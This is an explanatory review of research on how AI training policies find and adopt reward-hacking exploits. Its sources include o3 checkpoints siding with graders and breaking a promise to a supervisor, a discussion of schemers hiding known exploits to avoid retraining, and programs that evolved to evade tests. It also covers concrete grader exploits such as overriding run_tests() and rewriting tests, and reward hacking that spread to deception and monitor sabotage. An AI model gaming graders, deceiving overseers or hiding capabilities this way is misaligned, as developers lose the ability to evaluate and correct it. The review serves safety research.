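All these defences rely on an estimate of how often a policy will come across an exploit, which developers usually get by watching a model attempt the task. The estimate can be much too low if a later policy starts reasoning about how the grader works. In the map task, a policy that tries to write a good function may produce the early exit once in a billion answers, while one that first works out what the test program checks may notice the exit code on its first attempt. For a long exploit, such reasoning can make every step more likely, and these gains multiply.

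Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Good behaviour in training can't show how reward-seeking a model is, because a model trying to please the grader and one trying to do what its developers intended act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

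They therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained each copy on one set. In one set, the grader prefers a particular coding style and the developers prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If G is the grader, D the developers, f the style and ¬f its alternative, the measure is

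rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained only capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task:

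| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents. Most of the gap therefore came from the model becoming honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The two sets of documents may also differ in ways that Højmark and colleagues did not intend. The released o3 also had safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

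Training on exploits strengthened the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Learning an exploit in one environment could therefore make a policy more responsive to graders in others, which would raise its chance of finding exploits in many environments at once. The earlier calculations leave this out because they treat each environment's exploit propensity separately.

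*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can habitually skip difficult tests without thinking about reward, and a reward-seeking model can behave well. But on evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, some of the o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts or searched for the grader in up to a third of samples.

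A policy can also start with relevant knowledge that it didn't get by trial and error. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations. This increased or decreased the models' reward hacking, depending on the documents.

### Hints, threats and bluffs

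*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests a simpler choice, again with checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. The model receives an instruction about what number to give and a stray block of text indicating that an odd number will earn reward. The experimenters count how often it follows the hint instead of the instruction.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It didn't follow the hint when the text labelled the number a cost or a loss, so it was not just copying whatever stood out. The experimenters also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to reason in. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and still followed it.

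Warnings reduced this behaviour but didn't stop it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases it reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

This is a problem for deterring models with warnings, but not necessarily for deterring them with real penalties, because the model never lost reward for ignoring the warnings. The prompt also supplies the exploit, so the experiment shows more about whether a model will use an exploit than whether it can find one. The Brainfuck version does show that making a hint hard to read offers little protection against a model willing to work it out.

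### Exploits a policy knows and doesn't use

So far the worry has been that a policy will find exploits faster than its developers expect. A scheming policy might instead find an exploit and leave it alone, because using it could lead developers to retrain the policy or fix the environment.

In the discussion below the toy environment, one commenter argues that a coherent schemer would avoid such an obvious hack because it reveals misalignment that developers know how to reduce. The experimenter replies that a model could reasonably expect no serious retraining after such a minor offence, so it might take the reward anyway. The commenter still regards the hack as a sign that the model is not a schemer, but the experimenter mainly concludes that it may be hard to tell whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish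 these motives either.

If a scheming policy finds an exploit but doesn't use it, its logs look like those of a policy that never found it. The scheming policy earns no extra reward from the flaw, so the flaw doesn't help training select that policy, but training doesn't select against it either. For a policy that takes every reward it can, revealing the exploit and checking whether the success rate jumps can distinguish obscurity from hardness. This test doesn't work on a scheming policy, which could decline the exploit even after being told about it.

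## Simulator bugs found by game-playing and evolutionary systems

A policy can find an exploit without reasoning about its grader. For decades, researchers have described flaws that small neural networks and evolutionary programs found by trial and error alone, without any knowledge of software. A few of these reports give enough detail to judge how obscure the flaw was and how much search it took to find.

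### A flaw that took 380 million games

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator containing walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders got some time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. After that, the hiders gained a point at each time step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. No reward depended on using the objects, but the agents learned to use them anyway:

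| New behaviour | Approximate number of games played by then |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | 380 million |

The researchers had expected the third behaviour to be the last. But the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could drag a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, grip it and ride it to the fort. In response, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

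This flaw was in the simulator from the first game, but surfing had little advantage while seekers could carry a ramp to the fort. Surfing became valuable only once the hiders had locked the ramps away, so the more relevant wait is the about 270 million games after that point. By then the seekers had also learned to climb ramps, which is part of the exploit.

A standard run reached the ramp-locking stage after 132 million games, which took 34 hours. At that speed, 380 million games take about four days. A person playing one game a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to play that many.

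Getting that far depended on the scale of training. Baker and colleagues normally used 64,000 short stretches of play for each update. Halving this number barely changed how many games the agents needed to start locking ramps. With 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. Someone testing the simulator at a quarter of the normal scale would probably have seen no box surfing and might have concluded that the simulator was sound.

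The problem also stayed hidden in simpler versions of the game. Without walls, the agents reached only the first four of the six stages that Baker and colleagues distinguish, so they never got to box surfing, the fifth. With no walls and only one agent per team, they reached only the first two.

Small changes to the reward can also change how long a discovery takes. In a related game, hiders protecting food surprised the researchers by learning to push the immobile seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. This took about 70 billion samples of play when hiders were penalized for going near the outer wall only after the preparation phase. It took half as many with no penalty and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout the game.

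The researchers had fixed one exploit before the agents learned to surf. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, recounts that the first versions of the game had no outer boundary. The hiders would pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. The hiders then found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. As in Lyu and colleagues' simulated patch, closing one exploit left others for the agents to find.

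### Flaws that were easier to reach

Some flaws that designers overlook take much less effort to exploit. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments the reward rose as expected, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the agents' behaviour, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents could control them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting, then took control of the units. The researchers changed the boundary rules so the built-in AI could no longer take over.

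Foerster doesn't say how many battles it took to find the exploit, but an agent only has to keep moving in one direction to leave the area, so it could plausibly have found the exploit early by moving at random. The designers may have missed it because the game and the training software each worked as intended, and the flaw was in how they interacted.

The same agents had also exploited the reward. The researchers rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields, but some enemies' shields regenerate. The agents waited for these shields to regenerate and damaged them again instead of killing the enemies.

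Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, describe an exploit found by an even simpler learner. They recorded 10,000 games of random play in a level of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. They used the recordings to train neural networks to imitate the game, then trained a controller inside the imitation to survive for as long as possible. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned by trial and error. In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some simulated games, it moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way.

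The controller could read the internal state of the network that predicted what would happen next, an advantage Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an adversary with this kind of knowledge. The network's imitation of the game was also likely to be wrong in situations that rarely came up in random play, and a controller optimised for survival can end up in those situations.

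As a defence, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation less predictable by raising a setting called the temperature. They then tested the trained controllers in the real game, where random play survives for 210 time steps on average:

| Temperature | Average survival in the imitation (time steps) | Average survival in the real game (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
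| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the temperature in the top row, the monsters in the imitation never fired whatever the controller did, so it could get a nearly perfect score without finding an exploit or learning anything. At higher temperatures, exploits became harder to find and more of what the controller learned carried over to the real game. But the extra randomness didn't correct the imitation's mistakes, and too much of it made the imitation too difficult to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber were deliberately protecting against exploits by making them harder to find, and they could check how well this worked only because they had the real game to compare with.

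### A radio that nobody designed

An exploit can also depend on something outside the software. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer set the switches on a circuit board, measured the output and scored each circuit. It then combined and mutated the better designs to make new ones.

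Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. To get the search started, Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, and 10 of 20 runs then produced working oscillators. But some other circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the board's metal tracks acting as an aerial. The reward for strong output favoured this amplified noise, and the signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to score well.

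The board had about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues. That allows roughly 10^450 combinations, far more than the 10^38 or so possible values of a 128-bit key. But the search can build on the small reward a circuit earns for picking up a faint signal, whereas a nearly correct key earns nothing. Many different combinations may also work. The number of possible behaviours is therefore a poor measure of how hard an exploit is to find. Setting the switches, letting the circuit settle and measuring it also took only about eight milliseconds, which would allow more than 100 trials a second.

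No one could have found this exploit by reading the scoring formula, because it depended on the computers in the room. Other circuits also relied on their surroundings. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. When the researchers simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

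### When a better search finds something new

An environment can also seem free of flaws until someone tries a better way of searching it. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier learning methods often failed at this. Dharna and colleagues describe how Martin Klissarov's team gave an agent extra reward for events that a language model classified as progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so every monster kept changing its appearance at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the grader recorded a success.

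Earlier algorithms tested on this task hadn't found the exploit. The researchers suspected that the extra reward had made the agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. This is only one case, and the researchers didn't test their explanation, but it shows that a stronger search can find an exploit that weaker ones missed.

More knowledge can also keep an agent from learning an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that OpenAI trained on videos of people playing Minecraft and then with reinforcement learning. One agent learned a glitch that put an item in its inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the grader rewarded it. A version that had specialised in the opening minutes of human games didn't learn the glitch. The researchers thought this version already understood basic crafting better, and real tools lead to larger rewards later in the game.

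### How researchers collected these stories

All four main cases appear in *AI Finds A Way*, which contains 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen anecdotes include new first-hand material, and ten come from interviews, papers and other public sources. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories on social media and in their professional networks, and directly contacted some researchers they thought might have one. They left out most tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

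*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018, formally published in 2020) gathered first-hand accounts from people working on artificial life and evolutionary algorithms and checked them for accuracy. In one account, researchers wanted to keep a population of evolving computer programs from getting faster at copying themselves. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. Even blind mutation and selection can therefore produce behaviour that evades a test.

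First-hand accounts make it more likely that these events happened as described, but they don't show how common such events are. The 2026 call was for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially with behaviour that could be seen as unsafe, so researchers whose agents had trained for a month without incident had nothing to send in. Researchers who hadn't noticed their agent using an exploit also had nothing to send in. This could have happened with StarCraft if the researchers had looked only at the reward.

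The cases therefore can't provide a discovery rate, because they don't show how many flaws agents missed. If 1,000 environments each contained one flaw and agents found 26 of them, a complete collection of discoveries would contain 26 cases. It would contain the same number if there were only 26 flaws and agents found them all. The discovery rate would be 2.6% in the first scenario and 100% in the second.

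Even a few well-documented cases show that a weak optimiser can find flaws that are obscure to the people who built the environment. Designers tend to look for things that a sensible player might try. An agent learning by trial and error also tries things that seem pointless, such as walking off the battlefield or pushing a ramp into a corner, and training reinforces any that earn reward. Developers' failure to spot an exploit is therefore not good evidence that a policy won't find it.

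The cases are less informative about how soon a language model would find a similar flaw. At 10,000 responses per training step, a language model would need 38,000 steps to make as many attempts as the hide-and-seek agents made before they learned to surf. Many training runs are much shorter, and each response can take far more compute than a simulated game. But the hide-and-seek agents had to learn even how to move, while a language model may have read about the kind of software that grades it. This knowledge can raise its chance of finding the flaw on each attempt enough to make up for having far fewer attempts.

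## Training experiments that time the discovery of a loophole

Researchers can measure how soon a language model starts using an exploit by training it on a task with a known flaw. They sample the model before training to see how often it already writes the exploit, then count the training steps until the exploit becomes common. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

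### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first adopt the exploit with the highest exposure, defined as the expected number of rewarded answers per training step. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote junk answers by itself, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by junk strings.

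The researchers divided the 14 families of junk into three groups, with each family making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples depending on its group. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these doses among the groups, so each family got every dose once. In ordinary training, a policy may favour the same formats as its judge, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to an exploit. Rotating the doses changes the policy's tendencies while the judge stays the same.

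The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each, with 256 answers per step. Of these runs, 33 used a policy with planted junk and three used a policy without it. Every ten steps, the experimenters tested the policy on 100 problems it wasn't training on. An exploit's onset was the first test at which its share of the answers was at least five percentage points higher than at the start, provided the next test also met this threshold.

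In all 12 runs where the policy took up an exploit, the first it took up was the one with the highest exposure. A prediction based only on how often the judge accepted each exploit would have been right in six of those runs, and a prediction based only on how often the policy wrote each exploit would have been right in two.

Six further runs had only two planted exploits each. In one, the judge accepted a bare claim of correctness 90% of the time and a fake system message 30% of the time. The policy wrote the fake message in 1.9% of answers and the bare claim in 1.4%, but the bare claim had the higher exposure, at 3.2 compared with 1.4 for the fake message. The experimenters predicted that the bare claim would take hold first, at around step 84, and it did, at step 60. They correctly predicted which exploit would come first in all six runs, and every onset fell within the predicted range.

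A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. The judge that accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems graded ordinary answers with 98% accuracy, yet policies with planted junk exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge was 93% accurate, but it accepted the brace on only 13% of problems, and policies exploited it in just one run.

Exposure at the start doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit takes hold. In three of the six runs with two planted exploits, the other exploit later replaced the first, although its starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once most answers contained the first exploit, another exploit earned above-average rewards if the judge accepted it more often than the first.

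### How the wait depends on exposure

Higher exposure brought earlier onset. For the 12 first exploits, the experimenters' fitted line is approximately

onset = 281/x^1.03 steps,

where x is the exposure. An exposure of 4 gives about 70 steps and an exposure of 2 gives about 140. The exponent is close to 1, so halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait, as in the toy calculation for repeated rewards. On hard problems, policies took up an exploit in 12 of the 13 runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight runs below that level.

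The three runs without planted junk used the judge that was easiest to fool, yet the policy did not adopt any exploit in 300 steps. Its exposure was at most just under 0.03, which still allows about one junk answer every 36 steps. The policy therefore probably sampled some exploits but was rewarded for them too few times to adopt them.

Lyu and colleagues don't estimate how long such a policy would take to adopt an exploit, but the time can be roughly extrapolated from their figures. At an exposure just under 0.03, a policy that never became more likely to write the exploit would take about 8,000 to 29,000 steps to collect the 234 to 804 rewards that preceded onset in their main runs. The fitted line, which includes the amplification in their runs, gives about 11,000 steps. Onset would therefore take on the order of 10,000 steps, or about 2.6 million answers, which is feasible for a large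 training run.

This extrapolation goes far outside the range of the data. The exploit might take hold sooner, because a longer run gives each reward more time to make the next one more likely. Or it might never take hold, because other updates could cancel the effect of a reward that comes only once in 36 steps.

The same line shows a limit of checking a policy for exploits before training. The experimenters sampled each starting policy 4,000 times on each set of problems. An exploit that appeared in none of those 4,000 answers could still have an exposure of 0.19, and the line predicts its onset after about 1,600 steps. Finding no exploit in a check of this size is therefore reassuring for a 300-step run but not for one of several thousand steps.

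### Testing the claim that no exploit is too rare

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) claims that there is "no rarity floor" for exploits, meaning that rarity delays them but doesn't prevent them. The company sells training services, and the same page advertises free credits for running similar experiments on its platform.

Its researchers asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded stories that contained a particular word, without telling the model. They trained a separate policy for each word, for 100 steps of 128 stories:

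| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Expected number per step at the start | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 |

By step 100, 47.7% of stories contained "Tuesday", and the share was still rising.

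In principle the claim is right, because any exploit with a probability above zero will turn up in a long enough run. But the experiment doesn't test truly obscure exploits. "Tuesday" appears about once in five steps from the start, so the policy would collect about 20 rewards in 100 steps even if training had no effect. An exploit that appears once in a billion answers would take, on average, about 8 million steps of this size to appear.

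The wait also increased by larger amounts as the words became rarer. The fivefold drop in frequency from "Forgotten" to "Midnight" added seven steps, while the next fivefold drop, from "Midnight" to "Copper", added 27. "Tuesday" was half as common as "Copper" and took at least 55 steps longer. These comparisons are rough because the starting frequencies are uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, with "Tuesday" in just one. If the researchers did use 640 stories, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

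Even so, "Tuesday" spread much sooner than the line from the junk-answer experiment suggests. At an exposure of 0.2, that line puts the onset at about 1,500 steps.

Exploitation also began early in an experiment with LeetCode programming problems. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, with 256 answers per step, and told it that a function called run_tests() would check its code. If an answer defined its own run_tests(), the grader used that version, so the model could write a test that always passed. Before training, the model exploited this flaw or tried to in 0.09% of answers, a rate of about one answer every four training steps. It learned the exploit in about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it used the exploit to pass in about 79% of its answers to new problems.

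The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, may explain part of the difference. It was 70 to 100 times higher in these two experiments than in the junk-answer runs, although the rates aren't directly comparable because the LeetCode experiment trained only a small set of added weights. The policy also had little else to learn in the story task.

The number of rewards a policy needs before it adopts an exploit therefore varies between training set-ups. If the wait is also inversely proportional to exposure in these two experiments, an exposure of 0.03 would lead to onset after about 700 steps, compared with the earlier estimate of about 10,000. Changing the training settings can bring an exploit within reach even if the model and the flaw stay the same.

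### When hard tasks help an exploit spread

The difficulty of the task also affects whether an exploit spreads. Lyu and colleagues used a set of hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a set of easier ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy took up an exploit on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. Some exploits didn't spread on easy problems even with exposures as high as 9.4.

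Let q be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, with p again the chance that the policy writes an exploit and a the chance that the judge accepts it. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the average push towards the exploit is proportional to

p × (a − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

If the judge accepts an exploit 61% of the time, the fraction is about +0.94 on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 22% of all answers, so training reinforces the exploit. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 65%, the fraction is about −0.08, so training slightly discourages it. Training can't discourage an exploit that always works, such as the early exit in the map task.

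Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can be risky too. In another set of runs, the policy had to follow instructions such as writing without commas, and it got an undisclosed bonus for using the word "silver". The researchers changed how they scored the instructions:

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
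| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the single easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the policy couldn't improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. In the junk-answer experiment, an exploit could earn no more than a correct answer, so a policy that already solved most problems had little to gain. In this experiment, the bonus was added to the reward for honest work, so the policy could earn more by including "silver" even in a perfect answer. Easy tasks therefore protect against exploits that replace honest work, but not against exploits that earn a bonus on top of it.

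Attempts to discourage the word "silver" sometimes had the opposite effect. When the researchers banned the letter "v", the visible task became harder and the exploit spread more. When they told the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals, the exploit took off at step 41 instead of step 64. They suggest that mentioning metals may have made related words more likely. But they report only one onset for each condition, and onset can vary considerably by chance.

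### Why the starting rate doesn't fix the onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how much onset depends on chance and on training settings. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers contained an exploit. They ran 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using 33 combinations of settings. All but 20 of the runs had the run_tests() flaw. In those 20, a model could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the problem.

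A policy that used the exploit more often before training didn't always reach onset sooner. Exposure was a successful predictor in the junk-answer runs, but there the experimenters compared exploits competing within the same policy and kept the training settings fixed. Exposure can rank exploits within a run even if it doesn't predict when onset occurs across different policies and settings.

When Deng and colleagues increased the number of answers sampled per problem from 16 to 64, onset came sooner, as the exposure formula suggests. The junk-answer experiment can't show the size of this effect, because all its runs used 256 answers per step. A developer who samples 10,000 answers per step would see about 39 times as many rewarded exploits, but each would make up a smaller share of the update, so the estimate of 10,000 steps doesn't simply shrink by a factor of 39.

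The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. The experimenters suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when few honest answers compete with the exploit. They also built a simulator of how exploits spread and used it to choose four better orders. In real training, these orders delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, without fixing the flaw.

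Runs with the same settings could still differ a lot. The experimenters ran each of eight combinations of settings ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 24%, and for one combination it was 45%. The simulator, which they fitted to runs of the smaller model, had an average error of 11%.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero for a combination with less than half the usual learning rate. The experimenters record a run that never reaches onset as having reached it at the final step, so the zeros probably mean that the exploit never became dominant in these runs. If so, the lower learning rate kept a known, reachable exploit from becoming dominant.

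### Planted flaws that policies never exploited

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks where one model judged the quality of each answer and another added a bonus for an irrelevant feature. They tested four features on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions:

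| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | VerInstruct | not reported | none |
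| A fixed format | HealthBench | not reported | none |

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and bad answers early in training. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Features with low odds ratios generally took longer to spread, perhaps because training on the real task also discouraged them. Six cases are only suggestive evidence, but they offer another reason why an exploit's starting frequency may not determine its onset. Training on the real task can make the exploit more or less common before the bonus has much effect.

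A larger bonus sped up discovery less than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1, onset moved from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench, but only from step 316 to step 262 for the fixed format on VerInstruct. The format was also harder for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model got it right 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

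They suggest that the policy never exploited two of the flaws because the features were rare in those datasets, and that it would need much longer training to do so. They haven't tested this with longer runs.

Models can also differ in whether they exploit the same flaw. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its tests in another, and let them rewrite both. Of eight existing models, only two learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

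The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only answers that passed the tests, but o4-mini had cheated in 1.2% of these, or about 190 answers. Most of the models that had not learned the exploit before now started using it within 100 steps, and two eventually cheated in more than 80% of answers. Llama3.1-8B still never learned to use it.

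Khalifa and colleagues also removed the 190 cheating answers and repeated the experiment with one of the most susceptible models. It almost never cheated throughout the run, although the flaw was still there. An exploit can therefore go unused until a developer unknowingly teaches it through another model's answers. The examples may also affect which exploit a model uses. After seeing them, the same model almost always rewrote the tests, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target number.

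EleutherAI tried unsuccessfully to produce reward hacking in Qwen 3 models. It wrote about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and included a hint in each problem, but the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless a prompt told them to look for exploits.

The group then fine-tuned larger models on half of the exploit types and tested them on the other half. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded on about 35% of problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The two models were about equally good at finding these exploits, so they differed mostly in how often they used them unprompted.

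### Limits of the timing experiments

Developers would need to know an obscure exploit's starting frequency to apply any of these results to it, and very low frequencies are hard to measure. EleutherAI tried an indirect estimate while fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on exploits. The experimenters started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, counted how often the model went on to use one, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself.

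Early in training, this method underestimated the frequency of exploits by a factor of about 300 to 100,000. At the first checkpoint, its estimate was three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. The method targeted deliberate cheating, but most early exploits seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but mostly in an easy test that compared a model trained on exploits with models that weren't.

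Most of the flaws were also simple, and the experimenters had usually planted them or made them easier to find. The policy only had to write a particular word, a junk string or a few lines of code, so the results provide little evidence about exploits that take many correct actions in a row.

The choice of experiments also favours exploits that policies can find quickly. The LeetCode experiment used problems chosen to be difficult enough to produce reward hacking within a reasonable number of steps, and EleutherAI switched to fine-tuning when reinforcement learning produced too little reward hacking. Reward hacking therefore probably starts earlier in these experiments than it would with a random flaw in a real environment.

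Larger models may have very different starting frequencies, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning on models near the frontier. Most runs also lasted just a few hundred steps, so they can't show which exploits would take hold only after thousands.

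## Loopholes reported from the training of production models

Developers have also reported exploits from the training of production models, the ones they build for customers. The clearest example of an exploit that existed but went unfound comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The study used programming environments from the training of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The graders in these environments ran test suites that a policy could fool in three ways.

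### Exploits that Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed

Each of the three exploits takes only a few lines of code. One is the early exit from the map task. In another, the code returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. In the third, the policy adds a settings file that the testing software loads automatically, and the file changes the test report to show failures as passes.

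According to MacDiarmid and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 hadn't used these exploits in training but could have if it had discovered them. The researchers therefore took a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and told it about the exploits, either by training it on artificial documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. When they then trained the model in these environments, it learned to use the exploits.

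Revealing the exploits in this way comes close to testing whether the graders' flaws were hard to exploit or only hard to find. If the graders had been hard to exploit, the documents would have made no difference. They had been protected during Claude Sonnet 3.7's training because the policy had not discovered how to exploit them.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the model changed along with its knowledge of the exploits. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) identifies the models in this study as Claude Sonnet 4 models, from the generation after Claude Sonnet 3.7. And because the researchers told the models about the exploits, the study can't show whether a stronger model would have found them unaided, or how long that would have taken.

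Claude Sonnet 3.7 did find other flaws in its training environments, and Anthropic didn't detect its tendency to reward hack until late in training. A policy can therefore find some flaws while missing others that take only a few lines of code to exploit.

A later model may not need to discover these three exploits, because descriptions of all three are now on the internet, where developers collect much of their pretraining text. A model trained on those descriptions could start with the knowledge that Claude Sonnet 3.7 lacked, even if it is no more capable.

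Rogero notes that learning the exploits in the programming tasks also drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

In March 2025, before this study appeared, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model in training had learned the same early exit, ending programs before the tests ran, and had also learned to skip tests. Rogero reproduces some of the reasoning of OpenAI's models, including a plan to make a verification function always return true. The OpenAI result shows that a production model can find this kind of exploit without researchers describing it first, though it doesn't show that the model would have succeeded in Anthropic's environments, which were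 different.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its environments for exploits and for prompts that asked for one thing while the grader rewarded another. Anthropic says this review caught many problems. The company hasn't measured how many the review misses, but it knows from the policy's behavior in training that some flawed environments got through.

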